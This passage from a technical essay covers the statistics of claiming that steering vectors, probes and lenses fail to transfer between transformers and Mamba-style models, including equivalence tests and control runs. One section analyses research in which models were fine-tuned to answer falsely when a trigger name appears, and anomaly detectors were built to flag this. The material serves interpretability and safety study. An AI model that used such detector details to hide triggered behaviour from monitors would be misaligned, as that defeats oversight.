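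The figure of 12 is only a rough guide, because the standard deviation comes from four runs. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the requirement could be anywhere from 4 to several thousand runs. They also assume the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were 0.0056, as in the data, 12 runs per method would give only 36% power, and 80% power would take about 42.

They therefore recommend running a pilot of four to six runs per method, recalculating how many runs are needed, and then using fresh runs for the final test. They tried this on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. With five pilot runs per method, the final test reached 60 to 66% power instead of 80%, because most pilots underestimated the variation. A few seeds in this collection gave much worse models, and there is about a 60% chance that the ten pilot runs for two methods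 include none of the worst 5%. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised power to between 78 and 80%, but required about 50% more runs. They also advise using at least five runs even when the formula gives fewer.

When every run uses the same test items, as is usual, the observed variance between runs already includes all the error that matters for that test, so the team shouldn't add v to it when applying the formula. On one of the BERT tasks, adding v would have raised the requirement from 5 runs to 20. It is also a mistake to assume that using the same seed numbers for both methods pairs the runs the way shared prompts pair answers. In two comparisons of small image classifiers, the scores of runs with the same seed were, if anything, negatively correlated, so pairing them would have required more runs.

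A claim of non-transfer needs somewhat fewer runs. The team only has to show that steering has no worthwhile effect in the new architecture, so only one group of runs contributes error and the factor of 2 drops out of the formula. Suppose the measured effect varies between state-space checkpoints with a standard deviation of 4 points, including the error from prompts, and the margin is 5 points. If the true average effect is zero, the formula gives 6 runs, or 8 with the small-sample correction. Few teams can pretrain eight large language models to test one steering method, but eight small ones may be affordable.

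### When the same models appear in many comparisons

A study can make many comparisons with only a few models. The 110 pairs in the study by Armstrong and colleagues come from only 11 transformers, each of which appears in 20 pairs, ten times as the source and ten times as the target. If one transformer is unusually hard to steer, all ten results with it as the target will be worse.

To allow for this, Armstrong and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling models instead of pairs. This made the intervals two to three times wider and changed the conclusion for one tool, which scores answers to science questions. When they transferred that tool using a map they had trained on ordinary questions, average recovery was 16%. Resampling pairs gave an interval from 2% to 30%, which would suggest that some of the effect carried over, but the interval from resampling models was −23% to 46%,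 which includes zero, so the effect may not have carried over at all.

A study of new architectures could easily have the same problem. If a team transfers vectors from ten transformers into one Mamba checkpoint, it has ten comparisons but only one observation of Mamba.

### A test with three pairs of models

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) draws a conclusion about architecture from very few models. He tested whether one language model's activations could influence what another model writes. He trained a small network to translate activations from the middle layer of a source model into those of a target model. He then gave the target the prompt "Answer:", replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with the translated activation for a question, and let the target write 25 tokens.

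A trial succeeded if the activations for the resulting text were closer to those for the right question than to those for any of 19 others, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit set the criterion for transfer before the full run. Trials in which he injected the activation for the right question had to succeed significantly more often than control trials in which he injected the activation for a wrong one, after correcting for the three comparisons.

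One of the three pairs met the criterion. Transfer from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini succeeded in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), compared with none in the control (corrected P = 0.047). Transfer to Mistral-7B failed in every trial from both Qwen2-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, compared with 1 success in 30 trials (3.3%) in each control. He concludes that this kind of transfer is "architecture-dependent rather than universal".

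The study uses "architecture" for differences between model families, and all the models in this test are decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models. The result therefore can't show that anything fails outside transformers. An earlier stage of the study included FLAN-T5, which arranges attention differently, but it is also a transformer, and it was left out of this test after the translation into it failed.

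Both failures also have the same target, so the study compares one Phi-3-mini checkpoint with one Mistral-7B checkpoint. The two differ in size and in whether they were trained to follow instructions. Cárdenas Piepereit lists both differences as possible causes, along with choosing a bad layer and compressing the weights to 4 bits, and leaves the question open. He didn't inject Mistral's own activation for a question, so this kind of injection may not work in Mistral wherever the activation comes from.

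The P value was also calculated as if the 30 trials for each pair were independent, but they consist of 10 questions with three sampling seeds each. The seven successes could have come from as few as three questions. If we count questions instead of trials and use a sign test, the result stays significant after correction only if all seven successes came from different questions.

The null results for Mistral have the same weakness. If the trials are independent, 0 successes in 30 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 12%. If the three answers to each question always succeed or fail together, there are only ten observations, and the limit rises to 31%, which is above the rate in Phi-3-mini. The data suggest that the method works in one target and give no sign that it works in the other. "Target-dependent" would be a better description of this than "architecture-dependent", though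 even that would need more questions to support it.

### When only one or two checkpoints exist

Often nobody can train more runs. Kimi K3 is far too large for an outside team to retrain, so a team that wants to test steering on it has to use Moonshot's weights. The team can still do useful work if it limits its claim to that model. A developer who plans to deploy K3 mainly needs to know whether steering works in K3, and testing more prompts helps answer that.

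A single checkpoint can also disprove a general claim. If steering clearly works in one Mamba checkpoint, the Mamba architecture doesn't prevent steering. A failure in one checkpoint is much weaker evidence about the architecture, because steering might work in another.

When the team has one checkpoint of each architecture, it can calculate how much variation between runs would make the difference between them nonsignificant. Suppose steering has an effect of 20 points in the transformer and 2 points in the state-space model, and variation between prompts alone gives the difference a standard error of 3 points. The 18-point difference stays significant as long as the standard deviation between runs is below about 6 points in both architectures. If several transformers exist that differ only in their seed, the team can measure the standard deviation across them. It then has to assume that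 state-space models vary about as much, and its report should state that assumption.

With two checkpoints of each architecture, the team can estimate the variation between runs only very roughly, so a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors to each side instead of about 2. The team should publish each checkpoint's result separately, because different results from two checkpoints of the same architecture are a clear warning against generalizing.

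Another option is to repeat only the last stage of training, by fine-tuning the same pretrained model with several seeds. This takes much less compute and can capture much of the variation. In the BERT collection, Knopov and Shvai found that the fine-tuning seed accounted for more of the variance in accuracy than the pretraining seed on all three tasks. But they note that a comparison that reuses one pretrained checkpoint supports a narrower conclusion. Here it would show how reliably steering works in models built on that checkpoint, but not how much the result depends on the checkpoint itself.

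The team could also train several small models of each architecture on the same data. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines this and other ways to replace experiments that are too expensive to run. Small models allow a controlled comparison with enough runs, but the result may not hold at full size, and only experiments with larger models can show whether it does. Small models are no use for studying a behaviour that appears only in large ones. For example, if a 100-million-parameter model can't recognize that a user is wrong, it can't show whether steering would stop a larger model from agreeing with the user.

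Collecting public models of each architecture avoids training altogether and lets the test use full-size models. But architecture then varies along with everything else that differs between developers. König and colleagues point especially to release dates, because newer models tend to have both newer architectures and different training data. If steering fails in five recent hybrids and works in five older transformers, the cause could be the hybrid layers or the newer data, and adding more models with the same pattern wouldn't show which. A few pairs of models with different architectures but the same training data would be more informative than a long list of unmatched models.

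## Testing for absence, with a worked example

A significance test starts by assuming that an effect is zero and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that no test of this kind can show that an effect is exactly zero. Researchers can instead start by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, then try to reject that assumption.

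### Two one-sided tests

The usual method is TOST, short for two one-sided tests. Donald Schuirmann described it in 1987 for drug companies, which have to show that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in much the same amount as the original. Researchers fix a margin δ before they see the data and then state two null hypotheses about the true difference Δ:

Δ ≤ −δ  (the difference is too large in the negative direction)

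Δ ≥ δ  (the difference is too large in the positive direction)

To claim equivalence they must reject both. Each hypothesis has its own statistic, which measures how far the estimate d lies from one end of the margin, in standard errors:

t_L = (d + δ) / SE

t_U = (d − δ) / SE

A large positive t_L is evidence against Δ ≤ −δ, and a large negative t_U is evidence against Δ ≥ δ. At the 5% level, the cutoffs are 1.645 and −1.645 in large samples and further from zero in small ones.

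Lakens works through an example from psychology. One study found that people who saw organic food judged moral offences more harshly. In a larger replication, the 95 people in the control group rated the offences 5.25 on average on a 7-point scale, and the 89 who saw organic food rated them 5.22. The margin was 0.384 points and the standard error about 0.13, so t_L was 3.14 (P = 0.001) and t_U was −2.69 (P = 0.004). The replication therefore ruled out an effect of 0.384 points or more in either direction. Researchers usually report only the larger P value, because both tests must be significant to support the claim.

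Running two tests doesn't raise the risk of a false positive here, as it normally would. The true difference can't lie beyond both ends of the margin, so at most one null hypothesis is true. A researcher would have to reject that true hypothesis to wrongly claim equivalence, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Checking a confidence interval is equivalent to running this test. Rearranging t_L > 1.645 gives d − 1.645 × SE > −δ, and rearranging t_U < −1.645 gives d + 1.645 × SE < δ. The left-hand sides are the two ends of the 90% interval, so TOST succeeds exactly when that interval lies between −δ and δ. In the organic food replication, the interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.25. Each end has a 5% error rate, so using 90% doesn't make the test lenient. The four verdicts described earlier use 95% intervals, which are stricter because they allow 2.5% at each end.

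Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, compare heart rates in two groups, using an equivalence margin of 3 beats per minute. The difference isn't significant in either a small sample (P = 0.28) or a large one. The equivalence test fails in the small sample, so those data are inconclusive, but it succeeds in the large sample, which supports the conclusion that any difference is smaller than 3 beats per minute.

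When two models attempt the same tasks, researchers can compute the difference in their scores on each task and apply TOST to those differences. The standard error still has to reflect variation at the level the claim is about, such as variation between training runs if the claim is about a training method.

### When one side is enough

To claim that steering doesn't transfer, a team only has to show that the effect is smaller than the margin, so the test needs only an upper bound. Lakens calls this a test for inferiority. A lower bound is enough for the claim that a probe works at least nearly as well on a new architecture as on a transformer, because the claim still holds if the probe works better.

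A one-sided test needs less data than a two-sided test. In the earlier steering example, it needs six training runs instead of eight.

A test needs both an upper and a lower bound when a change in either direction would cause trouble. Suppose a team wants to show that its sycophancy vector doesn't affect refusals. It has to test both bounds, because fewer refusals could make the model dangerous and more could make it useless. It also has to decide which bounds to test before seeing the data. Otherwise it could test only the bound further from the estimate, which is easier to pass.

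### Steering, lenses and probes on Mamba and RWKV

The experiments by Paulo and colleagues are a useful test case because the paper's appendix gives results for each task. The study appeared in April 2024, and the AI conference AAAI published a version a year later as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025). The figures here come from the 2024 text.

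The researchers expected recurrent models to be easier to steer than transformers because of their compressed state, but the results didn't support this. In the matched pair, the largest shift in probability was 0.15 for survival instinct in Mamba 2.8b and 0.20 for hallucination in BTLM-3b. These are different behaviours, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The text also gives no standard errors for them, so readers can't test them for equivalence.

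The way the researchers chose layers can also make noise look like steering. For each positive multiplier they reported the layer where the behaviour was most probable, and for each negative multiplier the layer where it was least probable. If a vector had no effect at any layer, and the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of 32 estimates would average about 2.1 standard errors above zero, and the highest of 64 about 2.3. Errors at neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces the bias, but it is still larger in deeper models. Mamba models typically have about twice as many layers as transformers of similar size, so the bias probably favoured Mamba, yet Mamba responded less than BTLM on many behaviours. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another would avoid this bias.

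Steering the recurrent state also changed what RWKV-v5 wrote. Paulo and colleagues computed a state vector from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it once, just before the model's reply. When asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token, but a recurrent state carries the change forward. These examples were selected, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

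For the tuned lens, Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba with RWKV-v4 and with Pythia, a family of transformers, all trained on the Pile. At every size, Mamba's lens predicted tokens less accurately than the others at the same relative depth. They suspect the cause is Mamba's use of one matrix for both input and output, which also affected its logit lens. But every Mamba model in the comparison has a shared matrix and none of the other models do, so the data can't separate its effect from that of the state-space layers. Testing a Mamba model with separate input and output matrices could settle the question.

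The remaining experiments used models the researchers had trained to give false answers. For each of eleven yes-or-no tasks, they fine-tuned a copy of Mamba 2.8b and a copy of BTLM-3b to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They then trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions, to see whether the correct answer was still readable when the model gave a wrong one. They scored only questions where the Alice and Bob answers differ, so an AUROC of 1 means the probe matches the correct answers and 0 means it matches the false ones.

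Averaged over the tasks, six types of probe scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on BTLM, a transformer. The main table lists a BTLM score of 0.52 for one of these probes, a logistic regression on pairs of contrasting statements, but its task scores in the appendix average 0.71. Mamba's lead on that probe is therefore 0.05 rather than 0.24.

Paulo and colleagues also built anomaly detectors, which should notice when a model is behaving as Bob. They collected the probe's outputs from all layers into a list x, fitted a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the lists for easy Alice questions, and scored each hard question by its distance from that distribution:

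distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

They used AUROC to measure how well this distance separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions. They concluded that the detectors worked slightly worse on Mamba, but they didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance or was small enough to ignore.

### Testing the detectors for equivalence

The published task scores are enough to run both tests, though the calculations below are not in the paper. They use the detectors built on difference-in-means probes, which rely on the same difference of averages as a steering vector.

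| Task | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM-3b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.63 | 0.56 | +0.07 |
| Hemispheres | 0.83 | 0.992 | −0.162 |
| Science questions | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.13 |
| Sentiment | 0.93 | 0.999 | −0.069 |
| Inference | 0.88 | 1 | −0.12 |
| Authors | 0.69 | 0.67 | +0.02 |
| Addition | 0.90 | 0.994 | −0.094 |
| Subtraction | 0.97 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1 | −0.11 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1 | −0.12 |
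| Squaring | 0.77 | 0.59 | +0.18 |

The mean difference is −0.028. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.113, so the standard error is 0.113/√11, or 0.034. With eleven tasks, a 95% interval extends 2.23 standard errors to each side, from −0.104 to 0.048. It includes zero, so the detectors don't differ significantly.

The 90% interval runs from −0.090 to 0.034. With eleven tasks, showing equivalence requires t_L above 1.81 and t_U below −1.81. For a margin of 0.05, t_L is 0.65 and t_U is −2.28, so the data rule out that Mamba's detectors are better by 0.05 or more (P = 0.02), but not that they are worse by that much (P = 0.26). The experiment therefore shows neither a difference nor equivalence within 0.05. For a margin of 0.10, t_L is 2.12 and t_U is −3.75, which shows equivalence within 0.10.

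With this much variation between tasks, the equivalence test couldn't have passed with a margin of 0.05 even if the average difference had been zero, because the 90% interval is 0.124 wide and the range from −0.05 to 0.05 is only 0.10 wide. Reaching 80% power would take about 44 tasks if the true difference were zero, and about 160 if it were −0.028. Even with that many tasks, the result would cover only one pretrained checkpoint of each architecture.

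The average also hides differences between tasks. Mamba's detector scored lower than BTLM's on all seven tasks where BTLM's scored at least 0.99, by 0.10 on average, and higher on the other four, also by 0.10 on average. Part of this pattern is unavoidable because no detector can score above 1. But the loss would matter to a developer who needs near-perfect detection on one of those seven tasks, and equivalence on average doesn't show that the detectors are equivalent on any single task.

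The pass at 0.10 also depends on the type of probe. In the same calculation, logistic regression on contrast pairs passes too, but the other four types fail, with 90% intervals that extend to between −0.128 and −0.141. None of the six types shows a significant difference. For linear discriminant analysis, one of the four that fail, the main table lists a score of 0.82 on Mamba, but the task scores average 0.79, so the gap to BTLM is 0.06 instead of 0.03.

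A one-sided claim can succeed where a two-sided one fails, as the probe results on hard Bob questions show. The difference-in-means probe scored 0.027 higher on Mamba on average, with a 90% interval from −0.018 to 0.073. The upper end is above 0.05, so the result doesn't establish equivalence within that margin. But the lower end is above −0.05, so a team that had planned only to show that the probe isn't worse on Mamba by 0.05 or more would have succeeded. Two of the tasks, modular addition and squaring, provide little evidence about transfer. The probe did little better than guessing on them in both models, which makes the architectures look alike.

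### Exclusion bounds

Nobody chose a margin of 0.10 before this experiment, so reporting "equivalent within 0.10" would overstate the result. The data do support an exclusion bound, which is the smallest margin at which TOST would succeed. For the difference-in-means detectors, this bound is 0.09, the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. The data rule out a difference of 0.09 or more in either direction at the 5% level, but they can't show that a smaller difference is harmless.

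Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, make this distinction about their own null results. They studied what happens when developers replace a language model that grades research proposals with a newer version. The two versions might give different scores because their knowledge differs. Giving both the same facts about each proposal narrowed the gap between their scores by only 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16. Zhang and Yang report ruling out effects of 0.143 or more. They call such figures "exclusion bounds" because they derived them from the data instead of deciding in advance which effects would matter.

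Even an imprecise experiment has an exclusion bound. In a replication with only 33 proposals, Zhang and Yang obtained a bound of 0.427 and treated the result as inconclusive.

For fields without an agreed margin, Lakens suggests a compromise of using the smallest effect that the planned sample could reliably detect. For an equivalence test with 100 people in each group and 80% power, that is 0.414 standard deviations. The team sets this margin before it has any data, so the test can still fail. But passing the test shows only that the effect is smaller than the team had the resources to detect, which is why regulators object to such margins.

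An exclusion bound is still useful to readers who have their own margin. Someone who would accept an AUROC loss of 0.10 can rely on the difference-in-means detector in this Mamba checkpoint, at least for average performance on similar tasks, but someone who would accept only 0.05 needs more data.

### Bayesian alternatives

TOST returns "undecided" both for results that narrowly miss equivalence and for results that are nowhere near it. A Bayesian analysis can show how close they came. The researcher starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the difference before the experiment, and combines it with the data to obtain a posterior. The researcher then calculates how much of the posterior lies inside the region of practical equivalence, which is the same range as the margin in TOST.

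With a flat prior, which favours no value over another, the posterior probability that the difference lies beyond a given end of the margin equals the matching one-sided P value in a simple problem like this one. For the Mamba detectors, the probability is about 71% that the difference is smaller than 0.05 in either direction, 26% that Mamba is worse by more than 0.05, and 2% that it is better by more than 0.05. The probability that the difference is smaller than 0.10 in either direction is about 97%.

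A prior concentrated near zero would raise these probabilities, so researchers have to publish and defend their prior. Knopov and Shvai also note that the region of practical equivalence has neither the controlled error rate of TOST nor a formula for the number of runs.

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted the data. In the usual version, one hypothesis is that the difference is exactly zero and the other spreads its probability over a range of differences. If that range is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and the standard error is treated as known, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is

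BF = √(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp(−z²τ² / (2(τ² + SE²)))

where z is the estimate divided by its standard error. For the Mamba detectors, the factor is 1.4 if τ is 0.05, 2.3 if τ is 0.10 and 6.4 if τ is 0.30. The data haven't changed, but a wide range wastes probability on large differences that didn't occur, which makes zero look better by comparison. A team could avoid an arbitrary choice by basing τ on effects already measured in transformers.

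The factor R from the start of this discussion is a crude Bayes factor.

Bayes factors of this kind don't test whether a difference is too small to matter. If the true difference were 0.01, enough data would produce strong evidence against zero, even though a difference that small wouldn't matter to anyone using a margin of 0.05. Lakens sees Bayesian and conventional tests as complementary and suggests that researchers can report both.

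### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate how much power their test had, using the effect they just observed as if it were the true one. If this "observed power" is high, they take the null result as evidence that there is no effect. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, listed 19 journals that had published advice to calculate power after an experiment, and explained why it can't help. For a one-sided test at the 5% level,

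observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The P value is 1 − Φ(z), so anyone who knows the P value can work out the observed power without any other information. A result exactly at the 5% threshold has an observed power of 50%, and results further from significance have less. In a test like this, a null result with high observed power can't occur.

The reasoning also leads to a contradiction. Of two null results, the one with higher observed power has the lower P value, so it gives more evidence against a zero effect. But someone relying on observed power would take it as the stronger evidence for a zero effect.

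For the Mamba detectors, P is 0.43 and observed power is about 12%. The experiment was still informative despite the low observed power, because it excluded differences of 0.09 or more.

Some researchers instead calculate the power to detect a fixed effect they consider important. This is sound planning before an experiment, but it can also mislead when used to interpret a null result. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, the estimate is 2 and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The test had about 97% power to detect a true effect of 4, so the null result seems to rule out an effect that large, even though 4 is inside the interval. Like R, the power calculation ignores the estimate, which is halfway between 0 and 4.

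A rule that requires both a nonsignificant result and high power also penalises precision. As a team collects more data, smaller differences become significant, so the models have to look more alike to count as equivalent. With TOST, more data makes it easier to show that a small difference is within the equivalence margin.

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) accepts this criticism for a single null result but argues that power calculations can still be informative after an experiment. Suppose the estimated effect of steering in a transformer is six standard errors from zero, and an equally precise test on Mamba finds nothing significant. The lower end of the transformer's 95% interval is about four standard errors from zero, and the Mamba test would have 98% power to detect even an effect that small. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the null result.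 This reasoning isn't circular, because the assumed effect comes from the transformer. Comparing the two estimates directly leads to the same conclusion, since they must differ by at least 2.8 times the standard error of their difference.

For weaker results, estimates of power are too uncertain. Replication Index gives an example in which the estimated effect implies 65% power, while the two ends of its confidence interval imply 6% and 99%. A team that plans its next experiment from the effect in a small pilot faces the same uncertainty.

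### Precise results from an inadequate method

An equivalence test can succeed because the method was not tested fairly. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would do on each token, beyond what could be predicted from the model's own confidence. He treats a correlation of 0.15 or less as undetectable, because random and shuffled probes can reach about that level.

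On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small transformer, the signal from probes trained on fewer than about 400,000 tokens stayed close to 0.15. The results barely varied between random seeds, so the confidence intervals were narrow. With more than about 540,000 tokens, the signal rose clearly above 0.15. A team that stopped below 400,000 tokens could have passed a test for absence with a margin slightly above 0.15, even though the information was in the model all along. More seeds would only have narrowed the interval.

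## Controls that show whether the architecture is to blame

Even a precise null result does not show what caused it. Researchers look for the cause with controls, which are extra runs that change one part of the experiment and keep the rest the same.

Suppose a team finds a sycophancy vector in a transformer, uses a linear map to translate it into the activations of a state-space model, and sees no change in that model's answers. The cause may be the state-space layers, but it may also be the map, the choice of layer, the vector's strength or the software.

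### The same procedure between two transformers

The most important control is to run the same procedure with a second transformer as the target. If the vector does nothing there either, the procedure fails even within one architecture, and the null result in the state-space model is no evidence about architecture. A team that recomputes the vector in the new model instead of mapping it needs the same control. Paulo and colleagues found that sycophancy steering was weak in both Mamba and its transformer counterpart, so someone testing only Mamba could easily have blamed its state-space layers.

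Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, report a null result of this kind between two transformers. They asked whether one language model could help another answer questions by passing on its activations instead of text. The sender, Pythia-160M, and the receiver, Pythia-410M, share a design and a tokenizer. A linear map between their activations fitted well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 between mapped and real activations (1 means two vectors point the same way). But the mapped activations didn't help the receiver on 396 questions that each took several steps of reasoning.

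| What the receiver worked with | Replies containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| Its own activations, untouched | 8.8% |
| Text from the sender | 8.3% |
| A small mapped vector added to its activations | 9.3% |
| Its activations partly replaced by mapped ones | 4.9% |
| Its activations replaced by mapped ones, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Its activations replaced by mapped ones from a different question | 0.6% |
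| Its activations replaced by random vectors of normal length | 0% |

Adding the mapped vector gained 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 1.3. Replacing the receiver's activations ruined its answers. If the receiver had been a Mamba model, a close fit followed by no gain would have looked like proof that recurrent models can't use a transformer's activations.

Even with a cosine of 0.97, the mapped vector misses the real one by almost a quarter of its length, and if the activations for two questions differ by less than that, the error can hide the difference. Zhang and Xin interpret the result with mismatched questions as evidence that the match between activation and question matters, but 0.6% and 0.8% are too close to show this. They also multiplied the added vector by 0.01, so it was probably at most 1% as long as the receiver's own activation, and the next strength in the final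 run was a blend with a weight of 0.30. A strength between these might have worked better.

Mapped steering vectors can fail between transformers too. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small transformers on insecure code, which made them insert unrequested code into answers. Subtracting Gemma-2-2B's own steering vector cut the number of such answers from 49 to 28 out of 115. Vectors mapped into Gemma from the other three models didn't lower the number. If Gemma had been the only state-space model of the four, this would have looked like clear evidence of an architectural barrier.

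Sometimes a method fails to transfer because of how the researchers matched layers between the models. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports that refusal steering transferred from Llama-3.2-1B to the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family succeeded on 89% of test prompts with the paper's own matching method, but on only 2% when each layer was matched to the one at the same relative depth. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the target, matching by relative depth did better, at 52% against 20%. A matching rule that works for one pair of transformers could easily fail on Mamba models, which tend to be much deeper.

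One successful transformer pair is a weak basis for comparison. When Armstrong and colleagues mapped refusal directions with a map trained on ordinary questions, average recovery ranged from 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81% with Gemma-2-2B. A state-space model with 12% recovery would do no worse than an ordinary transformer. Even a state-space model that scored below all ten transformer targets would be only moderate evidence of an architectural effect, because if architecture made no difference, it would still come last among the eleven about 9% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 transformer targets.

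The transformer target should also resemble the new model in size and training data. A good design maps vectors from one source into both models in a matched pair, such as Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, and compares the two effects.

The prompts have to stay the same as well, because changing them can make a transfer fail even within one model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits, small parts of a model that reproduce its behaviour on a task. They wrote versions of each task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit from one version explained the same model's behaviour on another. They counted a failure only when the shortfall was larger than the noise from the choice of test prompts. Of 136 comparisons in three transformers, 43 showed transfer in both directions, 86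 in one direction and 7 in neither. If a team has to rewrite its prompts for a new model's chat format, it should test the rewritten prompts on the transformer too.

### How the map's training data can cause a null result

Armstrong and colleagues ran the transformer control on a large scale, and could use 100 of their 110 pairs for refusal. Recovery was 2% with a maths-only map, 54% with ordinary questions added, and 102% with harmful and harmless instructions added. These results all came from transformers, so architecture can't explain the increase. Sixteen harmful and sixteen harmless instructions were enough, and control directions recovered at most 1%.

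They attribute the pattern to what the training prompts cover. A linear map can learn how two models correspond only along directions in which those prompts differ. Maths problems are all harmless, so they give the map little information about the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which the refusal direction represents.

Their coverage score measures how much of a direction the training data support. Imagine splitting the direction into parts, one along each principal direction of the source model's training activations. Ridge regression, the method they used to fit the map, multiplies each part by s/(s + λ), where s measures how much the training activations vary along that part and λ is a penalty that keeps the map's weights small. The score is the length that remains, divided by the original length:

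c = √(Σ aᵢ² (sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ))²) / √(Σ aᵢ²)

where aᵢ is the size of part i. A score near 1 means that the data vary strongly along the whole direction. If they don't vary along it at all, the score is 0 and the map turns the direction into nothing.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus noise, the angle θ between the expected mapped direction and the target's own satisfies

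sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. The average score for refusal was 0.46 with the maths map, 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the added instructions. If κ is 1, the direction can be off by up to 63°, 28° and 6° respectively. If κ is 2, the 28° becomes 72°.

The measured results follow the same pattern. Refusal runs with a coverage score of at least 0.95 had an average recovery of 99%, while those below 0.8 averaged 4%. A team can calculate the score before steering anything, because it requires no labelled data from the target. If coverage is low, the map is probably at fault. A null result with high coverage suggests instead that the two models don't correspond linearly or that the target doesn't respond to such a direction. But the score can't replace the transformer control, because when Armstrong and colleagues trained every map on ordinary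 questions, the score didn't predict which pairs of models would do well on refusal.

Training data on the right subject isn't always enough. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, the science test, yet average recovery on ARC was only 16%. The tool for that test takes a question followed by a candidate answer, but the map was trained on questions without answers. Adding candidate answers to the training data raised recovery to 88%.

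Poor coverage in a map's training data also makes the models look incompatible. Maps trained on a single subject predicted the target model's activations fairly well on new prompts from that subject, with an average R² of 0.48 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). On the other eight subjects, R² fell to −1.94. One map trained on all nine subjects averaged 0.47. A team that saw −1.94 between a transformer and a state-space model might conclude that the two represent text in incompatible ways, when the map only needed broader training data. The study includes only transformers, so it can't show how well mapped directions work in state-space models.

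### Copying a vector without a map

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) copied a direction from a diffusion model into a transformer, saw no measurable change and inferred that the representations depend on the architecture. But we would expect copying to fail between two separately trained transformers too, unless the direction was first mapped from one model's activation space to the other's, because the individual numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning across models.

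A transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output for any input. Every activation h becomes Qh for some rotation matrix Q, and the matrices that read from the stream are adjusted to undo the rotation, while those that write to it are adjusted to apply it. (In common designs, the scaling weights in the normalization layers can first be merged into those matrices.) A steering vector v from the original model becomes Qv in the rotated one, so copying v across unchanged would do roughly what a random vector does.

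Separately trained models have different arrangements for much the same reason. In d dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is 0.016 for a width of 4,096, which is common in models with about 8 billion parameters. A copied vector would then typically push along the target's own steering direction with less than 2% of the intended strength. Real models have some preferred axes, so a copy may align slightly better than chance. Models fine-tuned from the same base largely keep its arrangement, and Syed cites earlier work in which one direction worked across several fine-tuned versions of a model.

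### A tool built in the target

A team that maps a vector into a new model should also build one there from the model's own activations. If the model's own vector works, then the model can be steered at that layer and the code reaches it. Otherwise the mapped vector never had a fair chance. The two controls have to be read together when the mapped vector fails in the state-space model:

| State-space model's own vector | Mapped vector between transformers | Likely meaning |
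|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Mapping into this model fails, and architecture is one possible cause |
| Works | Fails | The mapping procedure is at fault |
| Fails | Works | The model resists this kind of steering, or the setup is broken there |
| Fails | Fails | The experiment provides no evidence about architecture |

This control needs little data for refusal. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction built in the target from only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts had 97% of the effect of the full version. Tools that depend on labelled answers need more data. On ARC, a tool built from ten labelled questions had 70% of the full effect, and about 50 questions were needed to match it. For probes, the team should score the mapped probe and the target's own probe on the same held-out examples, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does, so that differences between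 examples don't affect the comparison.

Researchers sometimes blame the architecture for a null result before anyone has run this control. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that probes on the residual stream found no signal of sycophancy in Falcon-H1R, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, and infers that the information had moved into the Mamba layers' state. That is possible, but testing it directly would require a probe trained on that state. If that probe also found nothing, the model might be less sycophantic, or it might represent sycophancy in a way that linear probes miss. In most hybrids, the Mamba layers also write their output to the residual stream, so whatever the state contributes to an answer has to pass through the stream at some point. The original probes may have missed it there by reading the wrong token or layer.

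### A behaviour that already responds to steering

When the target's own vector fails too, the team can check whether steering works in that model at all by running the same code on a behaviour that other researchers have already steered there. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) provides one such behaviour. It measures how often an intervention makes a model report a chosen target, and the intervention worked in three generations of Mamba, in Nemotron 3.5 and in Pythia. A team that can't reproduce such a result on the same model should suspect its own code.

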